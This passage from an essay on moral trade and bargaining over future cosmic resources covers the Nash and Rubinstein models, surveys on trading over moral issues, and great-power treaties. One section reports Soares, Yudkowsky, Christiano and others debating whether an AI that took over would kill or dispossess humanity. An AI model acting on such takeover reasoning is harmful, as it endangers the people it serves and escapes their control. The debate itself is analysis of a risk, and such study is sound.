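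The multiplier also depends on there being agents who reason alike but want different things for themselves. The gains are smaller if similar reasoning tends to come with similar private values, and Forethought's authors disagree about how closely reasoning and private values are linked. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* shows that someone who is certain that everyone else shares her values has nobody to trade with. In an example with two value systems and square-root returns, as the probability that each side assigns to meeting the other falls, the gains shrink roughly with the square of that probability.

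People could also be wrong about which rule they are following. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls this "superrationalizing". Someone with popular values might adopt the rule of funding whatever most agents like, and expect agents everywhere to do the same. If she chose that rule because it suited her, agents with rare values don't have the same reason to choose it, and they won't cooperate as she expects.

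If the cooperation works, the shared good would have to appeal to a much wider range of minds than a human electorate. Forethought thinks this makes the shared good more likely to be what the correct values favor, because aliens with very different bodies and histories wouldn't share a human bias towards human-like minds. But civilisations might instead agree on things that nearly all of them find useful, such as survival, growth and knowledge, whether or not these are good in themselves.

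## What decides the minority's share of a bargain

When no shared good attracts most resources, the minority with the correct values has to bargain for what it wants. In the two-resource example, the minority valued all units equally, while the majority valued a distant unit at a thousandth of a nearby one. Both sides would therefore gain if the minority sold its nearby unit for any price between 1 and 1,000 distant units. Depending on the price, the minority would end up with between about 1% and 10.9% of all units. The two sides' preferences make a deal possible but don't determine which of these prices they will agree on.

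### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed the best-known answer. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be what a deal is worth to each of two parties, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be what each would have at the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

among the deals that leave neither party worse off than it would be without one. Each bracket is one party's gain from trade. If either party gained nothing, the product would be zero, so the solution gives something to both. A party with a better fallback, meaning a higher *d*, gets a better deal. And because the formula multiplies the gains, only proportional changes matter. Moving resources from one party to the other raises the product if it increases one gain by a larger percentage than it reduces the other.

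Nash derived the formula from a few conditions. The parties shouldn't settle on a deal when another would be better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Losing options they wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change their choice. He also assumed that both are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* that a different set of conditions leads to a different unique solution, in which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

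Tomasik applies Nash's formula to a contest that ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and animal welfarists a 20% chance. On his illustrative curve, the product of the two sides' gains is highest when the compromise is worth about 33 to the welfarists and 89 to the ecologists. The welfarists gain about 13 points and the ecologists about 9, but the welfarists still end up far behind because they started at 20 and the ecologists at 80.

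A weaker party can improve its terms if it has something extra to offer. In Tomasik's contest over paperclips and staples, power alone would give the paperclip group two-thirds of the resources. Suppose someone then designs a staple with room for paperclips inside, and resources spent on these staples also yield half as many paperclips as the paperclip group would make with them. The Nash solution now gives the staple group half of the resources. The paperclip group accepts this because it gets 75% of the most paperclips it could ever have, instead of 67%.

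### Patience, risk and other offers

Nash's formula leaves out the haggling. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, put it back in with a model in which two people divide a pie by taking turns to propose a split. If one refuses, both have to wait a round for the next proposal. Suppose that a share is worth only δ₁ times as much to the first person if it comes a round later, and δ₂ times as much to the second. Each proposer offers the other just enough to make refusing pointless. If the first person keeps *x* when proposing, and the second keeps *y*, then

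1 − *x* = δ₂*y* and 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*,

which gives *x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10% for both sides, the first proposer gets about 53%. This advantage disappears as the rounds get shorter, leaving only the effect of patience. The survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) shows that one side's share then approaches *r*₂ / (*r*₁ + *r*₂), where *r*₁ is its own discount rate and *r*₂ is the other side's. A minority that discounts the future at 1% a year would get three-quarters of the gains from a bargain with a majority that discounts at 3%.

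The same result follows from a Nash formula with unequal weights,

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*w* × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^(1 − *w*),

where a more patient party has a larger weight. If each point gained by one side costs the other a fixed amount, the first party gets a fraction *w* of the total gains.

If delay were the only concern, a minority that cares as much about the distant future as about the present would get nearly everything. But bargainers may worry more about the talks collapsing. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that they collapse for good, leaving both sides with no gains, and that the minority doesn't discount while the majority discounts at 2%. By the survey's formula for weights, the minority's share would be 0.12 / (0.10 + 0.12), or only about 55%. The minority might also be the side in a hurry, for instance if it wants to stop suffering that is already happening.

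Muthoo (2000) explains in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* that when the main worry is that negotiations will collapse, the side more afraid of collapse accepts worse terms. This favors a minority with linear preferences when the majority's preferences are satiable, unless the majority's share is secure.

A minority gains from finding a second trading partner only if that partner offers more than the first would have given anyway. Muthoo gives the example of a seller who would accept £50,000 for her house and a buyer who would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally patient, they agree on £60,000. An offer of £65,000 from someone else raises the price to £65,000, but an offer of £59,000 changes nothing, because the buyer knows she would rather take his £60,000. Treating the £59,000 offer as the disagreement point in Nash's formula would instead predict a price of £64,500.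 *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested the two approaches and found that people's behavior fitted the first better.

### The two-resource example again

How the majority is organised can matter more than any of these factors. Suppose it consists of many separate owners who each want more nearby resources. If one offers 500 distant units for the minority's nearby unit, another will offer 501, and the bidding will continue until the price reaches 1,000 and the minority gets all of the gains from the trade.

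Suppose the majority acts as one bloc and makes a single final offer of just over one distant unit. If the minority believes the offer is final, it should accept, and the majority gets nearly all of the gains. But if the minority refused, the majority would lose a deal worth almost a whole nearby unit to it, so the minority has some reason to expect a better offer. Binmore and colleagues doubt that bargainers can often bind themselves to a final offer. A majority that controlled the law might do so by fixing the price in a statute. According to Muthoo, governments also stir up public opinion before negotiations so that backing down would hurt them, though if both sides do this, they may reach no agreement.

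The last possibility is that two blocs negotiate and reach the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of their gains. If the minority trades its nearby unit for *b* distant ones, it gains *b* − 1 by its own values, and the majority gains 1 − 0.001*b*, measured in nearby units. The product is highest when *b* is 500.5, which gives the minority 5.9% of all units.

The table shows the minority's final share of all units for several valuations. The last column also uses Nash's formula, but treats the two groups as 100 equally rich people, one of them in the minority, and multiplies all 100 individual gains together.

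| Value of a distant unit to the majority (nearby unit = 1) | Majority's members compete | Majority sets the price | Nash solution, two blocs | Nash solution, 100 individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 10.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.0001 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 50.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.00001 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 10.9% |

When the majority values a distant unit at 0.0001, the minority can get anywhere from 1% to 99% of all units, even though each side's holdings and preferences are the same in every column. The two-bloc solution gives the minority a share just above the threshold for a mostly-great future.

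That solution is generous to the minority because it treats a group with 1% of the resources as an equal partner of a group with 99%. Counting individuals instead gives the minority a weight of 1%, which eliminates almost all of its gains. Neither way of counting is obviously right. A disciplined minority facing a single government might bargain as one of two blocs, but a constitutional convention with delegates in proportion to population would produce results closer to those in the last column.

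In the bottom row, the two-bloc solution gives the minority 99% because the majority hardly minds selling all its distant units. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution would give the minority about 90% in that row and almost the same results as Nash's in the others.

The outcome is harder to predict with more than two groups. Binmore and colleagues describe a version of Rubinstein's model in which three players take turns proposing a split and all three must agree. If the value shrinks by no more than half with each round of delay, every possible division is an equilibrium, including one that gives a single player everything. Which division they reach depends on what they expect of one another.

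### Bargaining before or after people are rich

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the same bargaining procedure can give very different results at different times, because people who are still poor may settle for goods that meet their own needs.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose a majority and a minority have 100 units of resources to divide. The majority's first unit provides good homes, health and long lives, and is worth 1,000 to it. Each further unit is worth 1 to the majority. The minority values every unit at 1.

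If the two sides bargain early, when failure would leave both with nothing, the Nash solution gives the majority one unit and the minority 99. A second unit would raise the majority's gain by 0.1%, from 1,000 to 1,001, while cutting the minority's by about 1%, from 99 to 98. If they bargain later, when the majority already has its first unit and will keep it even if bargaining fails, only the other 99 are in dispute. Both sides value these equally, so each gets 49.5, which is half of what the minority would have received by bargaining early.

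The majority has the same preferences whether it bargains early or late, but how much it would have without a deal changes. Early bargaining therefore helps the minority only while the majority's basic wants still depend on reaching a deal. If everyone already expects transformative AI to make them rich whatever they agree to, they will bargain today much as they would later. Need makes people on either side settle for less, so a poor minority could do badly by bargaining early.

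Some minorities also have a reason to wait. Tomasik compares a growing movement to a startup deciding whether to sell. He expects concern about wild animal suffering to spread, so he wouldn't accept a small concession on it now. But waiting is risky. He gives the example of Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. A minority therefore has to weigh how fast its support will grow against how soon everyone else will have what they need.

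### When one side has almost nothing to offer

In the two-resource example, a minority without a nearby unit would have nothing to sell, but it would keep its 100 distant units because the example assumes secure property. Nash similarly assumed that neither party can affect the other's wellbeing without its consent. If these assumptions fail, a much stronger party might take what it wants.

People have mostly debated this possibility in connection with advanced AI, with humanity as the weak party. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He argues that it would use up the living world because doing so would yield more energy than it takes. The rest of the solar system has far more energy, but the AI could take both. He adds that it would also have reason to stop people from building a rival, and that a capable enough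 AI could do better than trade with people by rearranging their atoms into a more useful trading partner. Soares notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after cars arrived, and that the remaining horses survive because some people like them.

A common reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The weaker country specialises in whatever it is least bad at, which frees the stronger one to do something more valuable. But as a comment on *Comparative Advantage and AI* points out, the theorem only compares trading with being left alone. It doesn't rule out that one side could do even better by killing the other and taking its property.

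Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that had enclosed the Sun would give up the same fraction of its sunlight by letting that light through as Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, would give up of his wealth by handing over $77. Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it, even though the amount is tiny to him. To get the sunlight by trade, people would have to use it to produce something worth more to the superintelligence than what it could make with the same light.

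Katja Grace (2023) thinks humans don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. She rejects the popular explanation that ants have nothing to offer. Ants could clean pipes, chase away other insects and mend things in places people can't reach. She estimates that a colony of a million could keep a small cafeteria's floor clean for about $5 worth of food a day. Humans can't get this work by force, and they can't trade for it because they have no way to tell ants what they want or what they would give in return.

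Grace thinks the comparison between humans facing AI and ants facing humans fails at its most important point, because AI systems could talk to people. Even a party with no skills can sometimes sell its cooperation. If ants understood the offer, people would happily leave honey in the garden for a colony that agreed to stay out of the house. She concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to humans. Her argument therefore supports the view that a weak party has more time and some hope of being paid to get out of the way, but not that it has lasting protection.

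Another reply is that the majority would lose resources by taking things by force. In the two-resource example, with distant units worth 0.001 to the majority, everything the minority owns is worth 1.1 nearby units to the majority. The two-bloc Nash solution already gives the majority a gain of about 0.5, so seizure would be better only if the majority lost less than 0.6 of a nearby unit in the process, or about 0.55% of what it owns. It would probably lose far more than that in a real war. But this protects the minority only if it can fight back. In a comment under Soares's post, Paul Christiano guesses that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humanity using less than a trillionth of its resources.

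Property rights might also survive a large change in power. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argues that AI systems with legal personhood could pursue their goals by taking jobs and trading within existing institutions, even if their values differed from people's. If many powerful parties rely on property law to deal with one another, each has some reason not to weaken it by robbing the weakest. This seems plausible while the powerful need one another's trust, but they could also agree to apply the law only among themselves, much as European powers made treaties with one another while taking land from Native Americans.

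Christiano puts more weight on a different reply, that sparing the weak takes so few resources that even slight concern for them could be enough. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and many other things they care about only a little. So he thinks the outcome depends on whether an AI has any small preference about people, for or against. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%, mainly because AI systems at war with one another might be unable to risk even a short delay.

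Soares agrees that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans, but he thinks making it care about actual humans is almost as hard as giving it good values in general. An AI slightly fond of people might replace them with a version it liked better, just as humans who set out to preserve nature might remove the parts they find cruel.

Even if Christiano is right, survival is much less than a minority with the correct values hopes for. If those values are linear, a gift of a billionth of all resources secures a billionth of achievable value. Even under the satiable formula used earlier, a billionth would give a group only 0.01% of what it wants.

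## Whether deals would be allowed, made in time and kept

Even a deal that would benefit everyone may never happen. People may refuse to bargain over moral questions, the law may forbid what they want to exchange, or the two sides may not trust each other to keep their word. Some deals are possible only while nobody knows how the future will turn out.

### Would people trade over moral questions?

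Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* provides the most direct evidence, from two surveys of about 4,300 Americans in 2024, a presidential election year. The surveys adapted Ord's proposal for donors to opposed gun charities. In the first, each of the 2,244 respondents was randomly assigned either party politics or the abortion debate. They imagined having $100 to give to their own side, while a stranger was about to give $100 to the other. Under the deal, both would instead give the money to a charity the respondent liked, such as a children's hospital. Among respondents assigned party politics, 86.2% accepted the deal, compared with 73% of those assigned abortion.

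Pelc then tried to make the deal less attractive. He ran the second survey in the last days before the election, included only Democrats and Republicans, and replaced the charity with the conservation of public parks, which few people feel strongly about. Of the 2,139 respondents, 83% still accepted. Among strong partisans 78% accepted, compared with 88% of moderates.

Whether Pelc described the other person as a moderate or as strongly committed made no significant difference. He suggests that people gain more from stopping a committed opponent but also dislike dealing with one, and that these two effects may have cancelled out. A simpler explanation is that $100 buys the same amount of campaigning whoever gives it.

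His own model supports the simpler explanation. Let γ be the value a person places on a dollar for their own party, and α the value of a dollar for parks, the shared cause. A dollar for the other party counts as −γ. If both people give to their parties, the donations cancel out and each gets 0. If both keep the deal, each gets 200α, however partisan they are. But someone who secretly gives to their party while the other keeps the deal gets 100γ + 100α. This is more than 200α whenever γ is greater than α, so anyone who cares more about their party than about parks would gain by cheating.

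Many respondents seem to have noticed the risk. When Pelc asked for their main reservation, the most common answer was that Taylor might not keep the deal, chosen by 27% for party politics and 23% for abortion. Moral objections were more common for abortion, where 29% said either that people shouldn't make deals over political or moral beliefs or that they would be betraying their own beliefs, compared with 18% for party politics.

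Pelc also told half of the people in the first survey about vote trading in Congress, expecting this to make moral trade seem normal. The information made them less willing to trade. The effect was stronger among people who judge actions by rules and duties, and it disappeared among those who judge them by their consequences.

The high acceptance rates probably overstate how many people would trade in practice, because the money was imaginary and nobody had to let the other side do something they thought was wrong. A website called Repledge tried to arrange real deals of this kind before the 2012 election, but it never matched any donations. Ord attributes this to legal questions left unresolved after a tied vote at the Federal Election Commission. Pelc reports that the commission eventually approved the site, but its founder couldn't raise the money to run it.

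### When offering more makes people angrier

People may react very differently to a deal when it touches something they regard as sacred. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this with 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All participants opposed the compromises on offer, but some were moral absolutists, who rejected any trade over the issue however much their people would gain. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

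Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The basic version included a painful concession. Settlers, for example, read that Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank, and refugees read that Palestinians would give up their right to return to their former homes in Israel. The second version added a benefit, such as $1 billion a year for 100 years or a life free of violence. In the third, the other side also gave up something sacred to it, in a way meant to bring no material benefit.

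The added benefit made participants who weren't absolutists less hostile to the deal, as ordinary bargaining theory would predict, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. A symbolic concession from the other side had the opposite effect on absolutists, roughly halving the odds of intense anger and disgust among the Palestinian students and cutting the odds of strong support for violence among the settlers by about three-quarters.

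People show some of the same resistance in less violent disputes. In *No Compromise*, Ryan (2017) found across three studies of political attitudes that people who see an issue in moral terms oppose compromises, punish politicians who make them and give up material gains. This was true of economic issues as well as others. In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elías, Lacetera and Macis (2019) asked 2,666 US residents whether the law should allow payments to kidney donors. Many supported or opposed payment regardless of how many extra transplants it would produce, but about 18% would switch to supporting it if the increase were large enough.

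This matters most to a minority hoping to acquire galaxies if other people come to regard distant space as sacred. The two-resource example assumed that a majority with little use for distant units would accept a small offer for them. People who believe that humanity must leave the stars untouched might refuse any offer, and a more generous one could offend them more. The minority might do better by giving up something sacred to itself, though a symbolic gesture may not be enough to acquire a galaxy. Spang (2017), in *Dealing with Disagreement*, argues from the psychology of moral judgment that respect for the other side can overcome the aversion to compromise, and that pointing to good consequences usually can't. If she is right, advocates of moral trade may be relying on the less persuasive argument.

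### Doing wrong in order to be paid to stop

Too much willingness to trade can also be a problem. Ord worries that someone who thinks animals have no moral value might start eating meat, hoping a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Suppose a vegetarian pays 100 meat-eaters to give up meat, and 40 people who never ate it start eating it to get the same offer. She can pay all 140 and end up with 100 fewer meat-eaters than at the start, or pay only the original 100 and end up with 60 fewer.

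Ord accepts that this could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas. He doesn't think it would make matters worse than having no moral trade, because people would stop making offers they believed did harm. But buyers may find it hard to tell when their offers are doing harm, since someone who started eating meat in order to be paid to stop looks just like someone who has always eaten it.

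Even honest traders face a version of this problem. In Ord's example of Victoria and Paul, Victoria has to trust that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, and Paul may not know this himself. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make "iron-clad contracts" possible. Such a contract could guarantee what Paul eats after the deal, but Victoria would still need a very good prediction of what he would have eaten without it, and Paul would have to let someone make that prediction.

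### What a majority can ban

Governments may forbid a deal that both parties want, and almost all of them ban patients from paying for a kidney. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a particular danger in majority rule, because a majority could ban things that it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. They compare this to the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. They suggest that, for a hedonist, this is arguably a ban on the best goods that money can buy.

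A ban can undo what the minority gains by trading. Suppose a minority with linear preferences buys 99% of all resources, and the majority then bans the best use of them. If the best use still allowed is 90% as good, little is lost. If it is a thousandth as good, which is possible if only a narrow range of uses comes close to the best, the minority's 99% yields about 0.1% of achievable value.

Mild distaste may be enough for a majority to pass such a ban, because a voter who supports it gives up almost nothing, whereas an owner who refuses to sell a galaxy gives up the sale price. People may also vote to show loyalty to a group, which Forethought lists among the ways collective decisions can go wrong.

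The minority could try to buy the majority's permission, but most democracies prohibit the sale of votes. Exchanging one vote for another is often legal. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. In 2000, a supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could agree to vote for Ralph Nader if a Nader supporter in a swing state, where Gore needed votes more, voted for Gore. Several sites closed for fear of prosecution, but Ord reports that a federal appeals court later declared the practice legal. Legislators trade votes routinely, and a small party that cares about one issue can get its way on it by supporting the government on everything else. This works best when the larger parties are almost evenly matched, but a minority of one in a million would rarely have enough votes to offer.

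### Deals that are possible only under uncertainty

Some deals can be made only while the outcome is uncertain. A homeowner can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes, because afterwards one side would be giving money away. Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026; AGI is artificial general intelligence) applies this to the period before an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development and capabilities rise very quickly. It considers deals made under uncertainty about who will get the larger share of future resources, how much there will be to share, or which moral claims will prove right.

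In his example of a deal over shares, either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take almost everything, and the two are equally likely to do so. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so *r* units are worth log₁₀ *r* to them.

Winning is then worth log₁₀ 10,000 = 4, and losing is worth log₁₀ 1 = 0. At even odds, competing is worth 2 on average, the same as having 100 units for certain. Each power should therefore accept any guaranteed amount above 100 units instead of competing. An equal division would give each 5,000 units, fifty times that threshold.

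If one power is ahead, it will demand more:

| Leading power's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Both powers prefer an even split to competing if each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. Outside that range, some deal would still benefit both, but the power more likely to win would insist on more than half.

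These figures depend on how bad losing would be. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, the even gamble would be worth 1,000 units, and both powers would accept an even split only if each one's chance of winning were between about 15% and 85%. If both had linear preferences, the gamble would be worth about 5,000 units to each, so a deal would only spare them the damage done by the contest.

### The cost of waiting

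The surplus left to bargain over tends to shrink as the powers learn more about their odds. Suppose the odds are even today, but in a year everyone will know that one side has a 90% chance. The surplus will then fall from 9,800 units to 6,016, whichever side is favored. Moorhouse proves that with these preferences the expected surplus never grows with time, whatever the starting odds.

The leader may still prefer to wait. Suppose it has an 80% chance of winning, and the two powers always split the surplus equally. A deal now would give the leader 5,789 units and the other power 4,211. If they wait, the leader's chance will become either 70% or 90%, with equal probability, and a deal will then give it either 5,308 or 6,989 units. The leader values that gamble as much as a guaranteed 6,091 units or so, which is more than it would get from the deal now. But the other power would get 4,692 or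 3,011 units by waiting, which it values as much as a guaranteed 3,759 or so. It can therefore offer the leader 6,150 units now and keep 3,850, and both will do better than by waiting.

A treaty of this kind would not directly help a small minority with the correct values, because that minority would not be a party to it. But it would leave at least two powers in control of the future, so later moral trade would remain possible.

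### Betting on the size of the future

A minority could take part more directly in deals that depend on how much there turns out to be to share. In Moorhouse's example, Annie and Bob will each own half of either 200 units or 20, with equal probability. Annie has linear preferences, while Bob's are logarithmic. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if there are 200, and Annie agrees to pay Bob 8 if there are only 20. Annie's expected holding rises from 55 units to 66. Bob also gains, because he will have more if there are only 20 units. Without the deal, his prospects are worth as much to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and with it they are worth 35.5.

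This gives a linear minority something to trade even when there is only one kind of resource. Suppose the minority will own 1% of the total, which is 2 units in a rich future with 200 units and 0.2 in a poor future with 20. It can offer the majority its 0.2 units in the poor future in return for more in the rich one. A majority with logarithmic preferences would give at most about 2 units, which would raise the minority's share of the rich future from 1% to 2%. If the majority's preferences followed the satiable formula used earlier, with *k* far below 20 units, it would give as many as 18, and the minority's share would rise to 10%.

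### Betting on which moral view is right

Moorhouse's remaining kind of deal depends on moral discoveries. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a view like total utilitarianism is correct, and that resources would do 100 times as much good if it were. Ben agrees about the probability but values resources equally either way. Without a deal, each will own 50 units whether or not the view is correct. They agree that Ben will give Ava all 50 of his units if it is correct, and that she will give him 6 of hers if it isn't. His expected holding rises slightly, from 50 units to 50.4. The good Ava expects to do almost doubles, from 545 to 1,040.

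With only two equally rich parties, Ava can at most double her holdings in the case she cares about. In a large market she could sell everything she would own if the view were false. If *q* is the probability that the view is correct, and resources would do *m* times as much good in that case, her expected impact grows by a factor of

*m* / (*qm* + 1 − *q*),

which is about 9.2 here. However large *m* is, the factor can't exceed 1/*q*, or 10. A minority with 1% of all resources could therefore hold at most about 10% if its view proved correct. Unlikely views offer more leverage, because resources that matter only if such a view is true are cheap to buy.

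Forethought points out that these bets tend to move resources towards people who act on the true moral view, whatever it is. Trade rarely favors the correct values so directly. But the bets need a judge, and moral questions are rarely settled firmly enough for the losing side to accept the result. Ava and Ben could agree in advance to put a question to a future AI model, specifying the wording, the date and the tests of fairness the model must pass. If the model had an undetected moral bias, the bets would move resources away from the correct view. If there are no moral facts, Ava and Ben can still bet on the model's verdict, but the verdict won't show that anyone's values were correct.

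### Keeping private promises

Private traders can use courts, arbitrators and escrow, in which a third party holds money that a cheater would forfeit. If breaking a promise would gain someone $100 and the chance of being caught is 5%, a deposit of more than $2,000 makes cheating unprofitable on average. Utilitarians may need such arrangements more than most people. As Ord observes, most forms of consequentialism tell their followers to break a promise if that does more good and nobody can punish them for it, so a trading partner who knows this will want a guarantee.

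Escrow doesn't work for wealth that the parties don't have yet. But if governments auction rights to space, people can stake money today and use their winnings to bid. The radio spectrum is a precedent for auctioning something unusual. People treated the idea as a joke when it was first seriously proposed, but the first such auction in the United States raised more than $600 million.

If a government gives every citizen an equal claim to the stars, those claims may be worth far more than everything people own now. To make a deal of that size, people would have to promise part of a windfall they may never receive. Forethought concludes that common-law courts today probably wouldn't enforce such a promise. If nobody may sell claims to space, the parties can trade only political influence.

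### Keeping agreements between great powers

No court can force a great power to keep a treaty, and sanctions would do little to deter a country that is about to control almost everything. But the preferences that make the deal attractive also give each side some reason to keep it. A power that already has 5,000 units and would fall to 1 if it tried and failed to take the rest should break the agreement only if its chance of success is above about 92%, compared with 50% if its preferences were linear. The task is therefore to keep each side's confidence of success below about 92%.

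The two powers could grow in step and inspect each other. If either grows too fast, the other retaliates while it still can. Arms control treaties such as SALT and START similarly relied on satellites and inspections, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses so that both sides would remain vulnerable. The method fails if one side can secretly build something decisive, because retaliation would come too late. Software and research may be much easier to hide than missile silos.

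The powers could ask less of each other by agreeing only on resources they expect to use in the next 20 years and negotiating again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one power has become stronger than the other by the time they renegotiate, it will demand better terms. Both would know this from the start, so they might spend the 20 years competing to be the stronger one.

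AI might allow governments to bind themselves in ways they can't today. Each government could authorize an AI system to respond to violations in proportion, even when its leaders would rather back down. It could also install a system that would damage its own side if that side broke the agreement. The other government would have to be sure that these systems worked as described, which may be as hard to check as a hidden weapons program. The same technology could also make threats more credible.

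The most ambitious proposal is a jointly built military force, run by AI systems that would enforce the treaty against either side. Any human force strong enough to do this would be an extremely valuable target for capture. Forethought suggests that the two powers could in principle design the AI systems together and make them easy to verify and impossible to tamper with. That would require knowing how the systems would act in situations they had never faced, which nobody can yet do reliably. A less ambitious option is for the powers to merge some functions, as European countries did with trade policy and currency, so that each depends on the other.

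Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would work but is "more hopeful than not". The methods can support one another, and a deal this valuable is worth attempting even if it might collapse. But governments would have to sign before anyone had tested the new methods, and leaders may find them too strange to trust.

### Selling the stars too soon

The main objection to early deals is that people would sign away vast resources before they understood what those resources were worth. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they quickly sold their vouchers for very little. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. A similar mistake with resources in space might be permanent, because people whose labor no longer had much value could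 not earn back what they had sold.

Forethought considers letting people make a deal only if they can show that they understand it, though any such test would be controversial. It also considers barring buyers from using what they acquire for weapons or for what others see as serious wrongs. Such restrictions could easily become the kind of majority ban described above.

Another safeguard is to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, and they refuse to enforce some very unfair ones. The rules for early deals could go further, and the parties could agree in advance to let a future AI model decide which deals to cancel. The judge would have to distinguish bad decisions from bad luck, because losing a bet doesn't show that it was unwise to make it. A seller who once wanted only a comfortable life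 might later want galaxies and argue that the deal was unwise because he should have foreseen the change. The early bargain that gave the minority 99 of 100 units, because the majority badly wanted only one, would be an obvious candidate for cancellation under such a rule.

The simplest safeguard is to cap the share of their eventual claim on future resources that people could commit. With a cap of, say, 10%, even the worst decision would leave them with 90%. But a cap would limit what a minority could achieve. A group with 1% of all resources could acquire at most a tenth of the other 99%, for a total of 10.9%. The division in the galaxy example, where the majority hands over everything outside the Milky Way, would have to wait until the cap was lifted. By then the majority might be richer and want the other galaxies for itself.

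## Whether power stays spread widely enough for trade

A minority with the correct values can trade only if it still holds some power when the bargaining starts. The fewer people who hold power, the less likely that is. Suppose one person in a thousand has the correct values, and rulers are picked at random. A ruling group of 10 has a 99% chance of including none of them (0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990), while a group of 10,000 almost certainly includes at least one. If only one person in a million has the correct values, even a group of 10,000 has a 99% chance of including none of them.

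### When concentration lowers expected value

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that concentrated power would make a mostly-great future less likely, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the correct values. In an exchange with MacAskill and Moorhouse, the commenter OscarD pointed out that when a small group does include such a person, that person has an unusually large share of the power. If 0.1% of people have the correct values, they hold 0.1% of the power when everyone rules, but one of them in a ruling group of 10 holds 10%. Their average share is 0.1% however many people rule, and concentration only makes it more variable.

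More variance in the share of power held by people with correct values lowers expected value only if value rises less than proportionally with that share. For example, a 10% share would have to be less than ten times as good as a 1% share. MacAskill replied that he and Moorhouse had meant to make this argument.

Suppose 0.1% of people have the correct values, and when they hold a share *s* of power, √*s* of achievable value is secured. If everyone shares power equally, *s* is 0.1% and about 3.2% of achievable value is secured. If one randomly chosen person rules, there is a 0.1% chance of securing all of it and otherwise none is secured, so the expected value is 0.1%. If the fraction secured is *s* instead of √*s*, the expected value is 0.1% in both cases.

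| People sharing power equally | Chance that none has the correct values | Expected value if value is √*s* | Expected value if value is *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Everyone | 0% | 3.2% | 0.1% |

The square root is only an illustration, but trade can produce a curve that flattens in a similar way. In the most favorable version of the two-resource example, trade multiplied a small minority's share by about a hundred, so a minority that already had 1% would have gained little from more power. If one person in a thousand has the correct values and everyone shares power, that minority ends up with about 10% of all resources. If 1,000 people chosen at random rule instead, the average is still about 10%. It falls to about 9% with 100 rulers and 1% with 10, so nearly all the loss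 in this example comes from reducing the number of rulers below 100.

If the correct values are satiable, the case for spreading power is much stronger, even without trade. By the satiable formula used earlier, a group with a secure 0.1% share gets 99% of what it wants. If a single ruler were chosen at random instead, the expected value would be only about 0.1%, unless rulers with other values were generous.

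Moorhouse, however, replied to OscarD that if the value of good things levels off quickly, the correct values may also be very sensitive to bad things, and more people with power could mean more bad things. On some such views, a hundred star systems used for punishment are enough to spoil the future. If one person in a billion would use star systems this way and eight billion people each own part of the cosmos, somebody almost certainly will. With 10,000 randomly chosen rulers, the chance is one in 100,000. On such a view, wide power is safe only if laws or agreements prevent these uses.

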